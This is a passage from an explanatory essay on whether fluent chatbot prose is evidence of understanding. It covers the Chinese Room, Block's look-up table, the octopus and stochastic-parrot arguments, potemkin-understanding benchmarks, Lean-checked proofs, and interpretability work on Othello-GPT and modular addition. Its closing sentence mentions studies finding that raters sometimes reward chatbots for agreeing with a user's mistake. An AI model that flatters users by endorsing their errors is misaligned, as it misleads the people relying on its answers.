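The experiment was small, and the size of the effect is unclear. The paper reports a partial eta-squared, a measure of how much of the variation an effect accounts for, of 0.062, but its own test statistic implies about 0.20. The voice was also prerecorded and gave no feedback on the players' choices. Readers might react very differently to a written chatbot that inserted "um" into a paragraph on diabetes.

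Even if the result holds up, it doesn't show that people ignore manner when they judge a machine. A person who says "um" is often searching for a word or dealing with something difficult. The players may have taken the recorded hesitations as a sign that the voice was working on the problem. If so, they made the same kind of inference as readers who take a fluent paragraph as a sign of understanding.

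Readers who recognise machine style have another reason to distrust smooth prose: they know that a chatbot can make anything sound polished. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, students given a faded, hard-to-read printout rated the author a full point more intelligent than students with a clean copy did. Oppenheimer thinks they saw that the printer was to blame, tried to allow for it and overcompensated. Readers of chatbot prose might similarly discount its polish, and might go too far and doubt a correct answer.

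People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate such statements with falsehood. Participants found this harder to learn when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. If chatbot prose works like repetition because readers have seen so much of it, they may be slow to stop trusting what feels familiar.

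There is little direct evidence about how readers respond to a style they recognise as a machine's. The participants who turned against "delve" in Juzek and Ward's first experiment may have known its reputation. The patients whom Chen and colleagues interviewed described the chatbots' responses to anxiety and exhaustion as robotic and impersonal. They rated the chatbots an average of 5.1 out of 10 for psychological support but 8.1 for general satisfaction, so they could find the manner mechanical and still value the information.

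## The view that fluent output is no evidence of understanding

Some philosophers and linguists argue that fluent text, however good, is no evidence of understanding. As in the garden-centre example, this is strictly true only if a system without understanding would be just as likely to produce the text as one with understanding. Showing that such a system could exist isn't enough.

Many specialists share this doubt. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, report a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed.

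### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a badly burned one, and storms out without paying. The program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

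Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes and follows the rules to decide which ones to hand back in response to others. He doesn't know that the writing consists of a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, although he understands only the English.

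The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough.

Searle argues that a program deals with symbols by their form alone, so it has "only a syntax but no semantics". He denied only that a program could be sufficient by itself for thinking. In 1980 he wrote that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. His conclusion is narrower than some summaries suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument as meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think.

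According to the systems reply, the first step is wrong because the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

If someone asked the man in English what the story was about, he would have no idea, but if asked in Chinese, he would write down the right answer about the hamburger. A defender can say that he now contains two systems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle thinks this begs the question, because the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the example was meant to show that right answers aren't enough. However, he assumes that if the man doesn't understand, no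 part of him does, which is what the defender denies.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have a map of word meanings, which the man's rulebook in the Chinese room lacks. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on the map. On a toy map with axes for deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A real model's map has thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings are close together. Many models can also connect the word "apple" to a photograph of an apple.

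Searle allowed for any program, though, so the man could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand. The map would then be in his notebooks, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. As for photographs, Searle had already considered a robot with a camera, and answered that the man would receive more symbols without knowing where they came from. So the newer reply depends on the systems reply. But it makes the systems reply more plausible, because there is now something specific in the system that could amount to a grasp of meaning.

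Searle himself regarded behaviour as some evidence of a mind. If a robot behaved just like a person, he wrote, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. On this view, good answers are evidence of understanding until we have another explanation for them.

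### Block's look-up table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine for which the other explanation is obvious. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which at least one party's side is sensible. The machine then works as follows:

1. A person types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
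3. The person types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block's machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. His example is harder to resist than Searle's, since few people would say that a list understands anything.

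Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. In his rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

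That defence works against a definition, but it makes the example much less useful for dismissing fluent output as evidence. If the full table can't exist, a long, sensible conversation is evidence that something else produced it. A language model is trained on trillions of tokens, a negligible number beside 10¹⁵⁰⁰, so it can handle new conversations only by generalising from that text. Block accepts that a machine built to learn and solve problems in general ways could have intelligence of its own.

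He also describes a more realistic impostor, which combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. Since people get bored, misread things and ramble, such a machine might do as well as most of them in a conversation test. A language model could similarly have learned general procedures good enough for ordinary conversation but too shallow to count as understanding.

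Block also warns that a judge might make the opposite mistake, marking down an intelligent machine for its "machinish style". Someone who dismisses a correct explanation because it contains "delve" and three corrective contrasts may be making the same mistake.

### The octopus

Searle and Block both assume, for the sake of argument, that the machine's answers are perfect. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that the output of a system trained only on text would eventually show that it lacks understanding.

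Their argument starts from a definition. Meaning is a relation M between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things speakers intend to convey, which are usually about something outside language. For example, "Open the window!" might be paired with the wish that the listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so according to Bender and Koller, a system that learns from text alone cannot learn the relation between expressions and intents, however much text it has.

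In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about similar things. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

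Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the prediction about GPT-2's successors has not held up. Bender and Koller had thought that no amount of text would allow the octopus to keep giving good answers, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

But memorising isn't the only way to predict text. Suppose a story says that Anna put her keys in a blue tin, that her brother took the tin to the shed, and that she now wants to drive to work. The next sentence begins "She went to the". A system that has only learned which words tend to follow "went to the" might continue with "car" or "station". A system that keeps track of the keys will give "shed" a high probability, and will do equally well if the story has a red box and an attic instead. Since training rewards accurate prediction,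 it also rewards keeping track of what the text describes, at least where that is the easiest way to predict the next word.

Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still say that the system has connected "shed" only to other words. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle". A model can use the word correctly without having felt a tickle, but critics of language models think understanding the word means connecting it to the sensation.

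This objection concerns grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about, and it has less force against models trained on more than text. Bender and Koller accept that photographs paired with words could provide some grounding. They argue that a model trained on every Java program, but shown no inputs or outputs, could not learn what the programs do. When colleagues pointed out that public code includes tests that specify the right output for a given input, Bender and Koller agreed that a system able to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. Ordinary text also contains many worked examples and descriptions of what happened next, so it is hard to separate pure form from text that provides some grounding.

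### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about the environmental costs, biases and other risks of large language models. The phrase means a system that strings together pieces of language based on how likely they are to go together, but "without any reference to meaning".

The paper builds on the octopus argument by explaining why a model's output seems meaningful anyway. When people read, they form an idea of who wrote the text and what that person meant, even if they know nothing about the writer. They can't easily stop doing this when no one meant anything by the text. So, according to Bender, Gebru and colleagues, the coherence readers find in a model's text comes from the readers.

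The habit can have serious consequences. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. A translation program turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Because the translation was fluent, the police had no reason to suspect an error, as they might have if it had been garbled.

People who hold this view cite tests of understanding that turned out to be easier than they looked. Mitchell and Krakauer describe one in which each item gave an argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. In one item, the argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should still be allowed to vote, and the statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early language model, scored nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words like "not" helped to predict the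 correct answer. When they changed the items to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

This shows that a high score can come from a shortcut, but not that every high score does. The reader's imagination also can't explain success at tasks that don't depend on interpretation, though a shortcut still might. A generous reader can find sense in "Cool idea, great job!", but reading generously won't make a faulty program run or a bad proof pass a computer's check.

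### Keystones and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the gap between sounding as if one understands and actually understanding. The title refers to the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

On this view, exams work for people because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways. An exam asks only a few of the possible questions, but well-chosen ones can rule out all of those misunderstandings.

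More formally, let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that humans might have. A **keystone set** S is a smallest possible set of strings such that:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

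In other words, any person who gets everything in S right has understood the concept. A model has **potemkin understanding** if its interpretation meets two conditions:

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

Any string that it gets wrong is called a potemkin.

Suppose, for example, that people have only three ideas of what a haiku is. Some know that it has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some think the pattern is 5, 8 and 5, and some count any three-line poem as a haiku.

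| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 3-3-3 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A possible model | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem alone is a keystone set, because only a person with the correct idea would reject it. The model also rejects it but accepts the 3-3-3 poem, and no person in the example would do both. So the question that identifies understanding in people doesn't identify it in the model. Such questions are sure to work for models only if models can misunderstand a concept in the same ways people do and in no others.

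*Potemkin understanding in large language models* opens with an example about rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". The word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

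A person who didn't know what ABAB meant might have chosen "soft", but wouldn't have given the right explanation. A person who thought that "out" and "soft" rhyme would have given a different answer to the last question. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that no human understanding of the concept fits all three answers. One poem is weak evidence, though, because a person might make the same slip through carelessness.

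### How often the models failed

They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined every concept, which gave 224 definitions, and the researchers graded these themselves. A correct definition served as the keystone. There were then three kinds of task:

- **Classifying:** the model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The examples included entries from recent poetry competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled for psychological biases.
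- **Generating:** the model produced an instance that met certain constraints, such as a game with a given number of players in which one has a strictly dominant strategy.
- **Editing:** the model changed or completed something so that it became an instance of the concept, or stopped being one.

The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The table gives each model's failure rate on the tasks for concepts it had defined correctly.

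| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A model that guessed would classify half the examples wrongly, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying to make 1 mean chance. The overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27% of the examples wrong. The researchers did not double the rates for generating and editing, so the models failed 40% of the time at those tasks.

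One objection is that a definition is too easy to serve as a keystone. We might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until they have used it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that met this stricter requirement were only modestly more likely to succeed on ten further questions.

The comparison with people is less secure. The framework assumes that anyone who can define these concepts can also use them. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they give no human error rate for the same tasks. Many economics students can define Pareto optimality and still get an exercise wrong. Some of the labels are also debatable, particularly those for whether a stranger's Reddit post shows a psychological bias.

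They also tested whether the models contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. The average inconsistency was 0.22 on the same doubled scale, which means the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 only 2%. Since DeepSeek-R1 got about half of the editing tasks wrong, such contradictions can't account for most of its failures. It may have used a consistent but mistaken version of the concepts, or had the right version and failed to carry out the edits.

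A further, automatic test began with questions from a standard exam for language models. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote and graded slightly wrong answers, to check that it didn't mark everything correct. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, which gives a doubled failure rate of 0.62. In one case, Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong.

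Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on potemkins, because a model can also make a mistake and fail to notice it. The figure is a lower bound only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. Some could come from an arithmetic slip, an ambiguous question, or an answer that was supposed to be wrong but happened to be right.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) disputes this interpretation of the failures. In people, the abilities to explain a rule, apply it and spot violations usually go together. In a model they may be only loosely connected, so the rhyme example could show a real but poorly coordinated understanding. From the answers alone, we can't tell whether GPT-4o had no mechanism for applying the rhyme scheme, or had one that it didn't use, misapplied or overrode. This is a fair objection to the word "illusion", but most readers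 of chatbots infer from a good explanation that the model can use what it explains, and that inference is still unsound.

### What would survive if newer models passed

The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. No one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

The closest successor is *PotARCin* (2026), which uses puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Five models wrote each rule as a computer program, then classified examples, generated new ones and worked backwards from results. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with the program 21% of the time on one set of puzzles and 17% on another. So most of these mistakes contradicted a rule that the model had already stated correctly. The percentages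 don't measure how often the models made such mistakes.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could detect altered definitions. Every model missed the change in 69 definitions, 62 of which had structural changes, such as a missing piece of information. In another 78 cases, the two models that reasoned in writing before answering both accepted an altered definition that at least one other model rejected. In one of these definitions, a standby component takes over when a failure occurs, with no mention that the failure must be in the primary component. A human reader could easily miss that too. More tellingly, some models identified a possible problem while reasoning in writing but accepted the definition anyway.

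If a 2026 model passed every task in the original study without having trained on the answers, the charge of potemkin understanding would fail for those 32 concepts. The benchmark is public, so a convincing rerun would need new concepts and examples.

The point about exams would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how well any particular model does. A good definition is strong evidence of understanding in a person because of what we know about people. For a model, someone has to check whether good definitions and correct use go together. If they did so over thousands of new concepts, that record would make a good definition from the model good evidence that it could use the concept.

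Searle's and Block's arguments would not be affected, since both already assume perfect answers. Bender and Koller's claim about grounding would also stand, but their prediction that the output of a system trained on text would reveal its lack of understanding would look even weaker. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that very large models might pass any test using statistical correlations too subtle for people to notice. But they also ask whether it would still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts if they gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding. A critic who called them shortcuts whatever the model could do would no longer be relying on test results, and would have to defend a definition of understanding that no performance could satisfy.

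## The view that language models do understand some things

People who think language models understand some things can accept that fluent text proves very little. The best case for their view rests on what models can do in tasks where the wording of an answer doesn't count, and on what researchers have found inside the models. Their claim is also limited, because a model could understand addition without understanding grief.

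### Proofs that a computer has checked

A formal proof breaks a mathematical argument into steps so small that a computer can verify each one. Lean is a programming language for writing and checking such proofs. A textbook might call it obvious that the sum of two even numbers is even. In slightly simplified form, a Lean proof has to spell out the following:

1. Since a is even, a = 2m for some whole number m.
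2. Since b is even, b = 2n for some whole number n.
3. So a + b = 2m + 2n.
4. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
5. Since m + n is a whole number, a + b is even by definition.

A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps, definitions and axioms by a fixed set of rules. If the fourth line had 2mn on the right, the kernel would reject the proof, even if the explanation next to it were confidently worded.

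Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim of formalizing proofs as eliminating persuasion and expertise from the checking process. Human referees can miss mistakes in a convincing paper. When the company Axiom Math put the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, into the proof assistant Lean, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

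A proof checked by the kernel establishes a formal statement relative to its axioms and assumptions, as Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why*. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original conjecture meant. If someone mistakenly defined "even" as "divisible by four", the proof above would still work with small changes, but it would be about different numbers. noze warns in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that this kind of mistake triggers no error message and produces a theorem that is true but not the one intended.

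On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A wave can become very intense at one moment, and the conjecture limits how intense it can be on average over time. A Lean version of the proof followed the next day, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on 26 October. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle.

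No one had proved the conjecture before, so the models can't have copied the proof from their training text. They also had to use the proof's definitions correctly every time. A model with potemkin understanding defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, so its proof would fail at the first misapplication.

A proof can also be correct when the prose around it inspires no confidence. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher complains that another OpenAI manuscript explains routine set-up at length, then introduces its central idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious. Such writing normally makes the researcher suspect that the authors are hiding something. But this result had a Lean proof, so the style was a poor guide to whether the mathematics was right.

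The same complaint also gives sceptics some support. A mathematician who understood the proof would normally know which idea was new and point it out. The model may have been unable to tell which step mattered, or its training may just have done little to improve its expository writing. The researcher adds that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding", and OpenAI calls its October manuscripts a form of "raw research data". Those remarks are about what human readers get from the proofs, not what the model understood in finding them.

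### Whether the proofs come from search

Because a checker can separate valid proofs from invalid ones, a system could in principle find proofs without being able to recognise one itself. A program that generated every possible string of symbols, shortest first, would eventually prove anything provable, but nobody would say that it understood mathematics.

Such a program would take far too long, for the same reason that nobody could build Block's table of conversations. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, with ten reasonable-looking options at each step and only one that leads to the goal. There are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of steps. The checker can't guide the search on its own, because it accepts any valid step, including one that leads nowhere.

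In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each result in an earlier batch, released by OpenAI on 6 October, took as much computation as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If a draft of the invented proof were 10,000 tokens long, 20 million tokens would be enough for 2,000 drafts. For one draft in 2,000 to succeed on average, the model would need about a 96% chance of picking the right option at each step, compared with 10% for guessing. The true figure could be much lower, because real proofs often have several workable routes and a model can repair a draft without starting again, but it would still have to be far better than chance.

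Other results used far more computation. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up". Even that many agents could try only a negligible fraction of the possible arguments. Human mathematicians also try many ideas that fail, and a large part of what we call their understanding of a subject is skill at choosing which ideas to try.

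The success rate supports this reply less directly. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. The 6 October release covered 372 of them, and according to Leech and colleagues, the model fully solved 63% of those. It therefore failed to solve most of the 4,000, but no mathematician could solve more than a handful of them, so the failures are weak evidence that the model lacked understanding. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find by trying many cases.

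It is less clear how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote that the new system could be a step towards general intelligence or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". OpenAI had not published enough about the system's training to show which. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added machinery to search through proof strategies. But that was an earlier model, so its result doesn't settle Marcus's question about the one used in October.

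A critic can still say that the guidance is a very refined sense of what proofs tend to look like. It is hard to tell from the finished proof alone whether that sense differs from understanding, which is one reason to look at how models produce their answers.

### Concepts as directions inside a model

Many different mechanisms could predict text well, and some might involve understanding. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that predicting tokens is all a language model does, since it is trained to predict the next one. The fallacy is to treat the training goal as a full description of what the system does.

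Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that some language models do understand some things. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of them as they change. Principled understanding connects many facts through a general rule.

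Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the model's activations from a large set of possible components, with a penalty for using more than a few at a time. Each component corresponds to a direction in the activations, called a feature.

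One feature was active when a text named the Golden Gate Bridge or only described it, in several languages, and when the model received a picture of it. The researchers also checked what else activated the feature, in case it represented bridges or landmarks in general. Only the Golden Gate Bridge produced its strongest activations.

A part of the model could respond to the bridge without affecting what the model wrote, so the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude had previously said that it had no physical form when asked about it. It now answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and suspension cables. The feature evidently helped determine what the model wrote about.

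This is good evidence that the model connects very different descriptions of the same thing. It is weaker evidence that the model understands what a bridge is, which would also require linking bridges correctly to ideas such as crossing water and carrying traffic. Researchers still dispute how reliably sparse autoencoders recover the features a model uses.

### A model that tracks an Othello board

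In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it a board or the rules. To test whether it had memorised games, they excluded from its training data all games with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games. The model still predicted legal moves in those games.

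They then looked for the board inside the model with probes. A probe is a small separate model that tries to read a fact from another model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, b is a constant, and w · x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. In the simplest case, a positive score means the fact holds and a negative score means it doesn't.

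Linear probes did badly when Li and colleagues used them to detect black and white discs. More complex probes could read the board with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but a sceptic could reply that a complex probe might be working out the board itself from tangled information. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when used to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of colours. These labels make sense for a model that has to predict moves for both sides, because they let the same rule for a legal move apply on every turn.

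Both groups also changed the model's internal record of the board. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc from black to white in the activations, without changing the list of moves, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. So the model was using this record to choose moves.

Othello-GPT's internal representation counts as a world model by Millière and Buckner's minimal definition, because its structure mirrors the board's and the system's success depends on that match. They also describe two stricter standards. One requires the world model to be coherent as a whole, and the other requires the system to use it for planning, for example by trying out future moves. They know of no evidence that Othello-GPT plans this way, but they cite a chess-playing model that looks several moves ahead.

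Othello is also an unusually simple world. It has 64 squares with three possible states each, fixed rules and no hidden information. Success there doesn't show that a chatbot tracks a patient's symptoms or a company's accounts equally well.

### From memorised sums to a general method

The experiment on principled understanding used a very small network and one kind of arithmetic, addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round after 112, as the hours on a clock do after 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13.

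Nanda and colleagues trained the network on some of these sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

When they examined the finished network, they found that it represented each number as an angle on a circle. It used the standard formulas for adding angles, such as:

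cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Angles wrap round by themselves, so the network needed no separate step for the remainder. In simplified form, it then scored each possible answer c to the sum a + b as follows:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

The network added up this cosine for five values of k, which sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. The table shows why it needed more than one, using the scores for 55 + 71 with three values of k chosen for illustration.

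| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 69 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With k = 1, the scores for 13 and 14 are almost the same. A larger k separates neighbours but gives high scores to some distant numbers, such as 69 when k = 2. Only the correct answer scores well for every k.

The researchers also traced how the method developed by disabling, at different points in training, either the parts of the model that carried it out or everything else. They found that the general method was already forming while the test scores were still poor. The scores jumped only later, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

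Of the three experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence of a grasp of how facts are connected. The network replaced a partial list of the 12,769 possible sums with one rule that covers them all. But it was trained only on these sums, so it had no information about what numbers are used for. Its method was also fixed once training ended. Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding crystallised, and contrast it with fluid understanding, which means finding a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem. In 2025 they thought language models were much weaker at this. The 2026 proofs are evidence of considerable progress, since the models had to find new connections between known facts after training.

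### Mixed mechanisms and an impossible map

Large language models rarely rely on a single method. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that put the answer near 92 and others that worked out its final digits. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe such systems as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text and crude shortcuts to general rules, with many working at once.

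Later work found that even Othello-GPT combines its internal board with many local rules. One rule updates certain squares only when a player has just moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the model favour edge squares late in the game because moves there are more common by then. The model also seemed to use the internal board less in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough.

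The mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers found a circuit, a group of components that work together, which handled the logical form of an argument correctly whatever its subject. Other parts of the model responded to whether the statements were plausible, and could override the circuit. When they did, the model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as that all apples are vegetations.

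People and language models make some of the same mistakes. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that people more readily accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and that language models show the same bias. So the use of shortcuts can't by itself rule out understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think that, unlike language models, people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle. They conclude that good results, even over a wide range of tasks, can't show whether a model used a principle or a collection of shortcuts.

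A vivid example of the problem comes from Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some with physically impossible orientations and others that would have needed flyovers to cross other streets.

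They also compared different routes to the same corner. The same onward turns should be possible after either route, but the models often treated the two cases differently. When the researchers forced detours, many routes failed. Models trained on random wanderings through the city handled detours better than those trained on efficient routes, so the incoherence depended partly on the training data.

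Each turn could therefore be right even though the model had no coherent picture of the city. The directions resemble a fluent explanation whose sentences are each plausible but don't fit together. The result means that researchers can't infer a world model from correct output, and that finding part of one doesn't show that the rest is sound. It doesn't undo the findings about Othello or addition, which come from other models.

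### The philosophical dispute in 2026

According to Millière and Buckner, researchers remain sharply divided and have no agreed way to settle their disagreements. This is partly because a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, by exploiting a superficial pattern, and can fail for unrelated reasons even when it has the ability. Millière and Buckner recommend combining carefully controlled experiments with interventions inside the model, as in the Othello work.

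One reply to the argument that a system trained only on text can't connect words to the world draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. A student who has heard the name "Gödel" but has false beliefs about what Gödel proved still refers to him, because a chain of earlier speakers leads back to him. Some philosophers argue that a model's words can refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers had, and it is disputed whether a model can have such an intention or needs one.

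Another reply is that many words get their meaning from their connections to other words. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning even though no such machine exists. Text contains much evidence about these connections, so a model could learn them. But it isn't clear that learning which words go together amounts to understanding which claims follow from others.

Many philosophers think that an internal state represents something only if it has the job of tracking that thing, a job it can fail at. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text may not give a model's internal states such a job, but that training on human preferences can, because raters reward answers for factual accuracy. If they are right, the training that may have taught chatbots to say "Great question!" could also connect some of their words to the world. It can do this only to the extent that raters reward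 accuracy, and the studies of sycophancy found that they sometimes reward agreement with a user's mistake instead.

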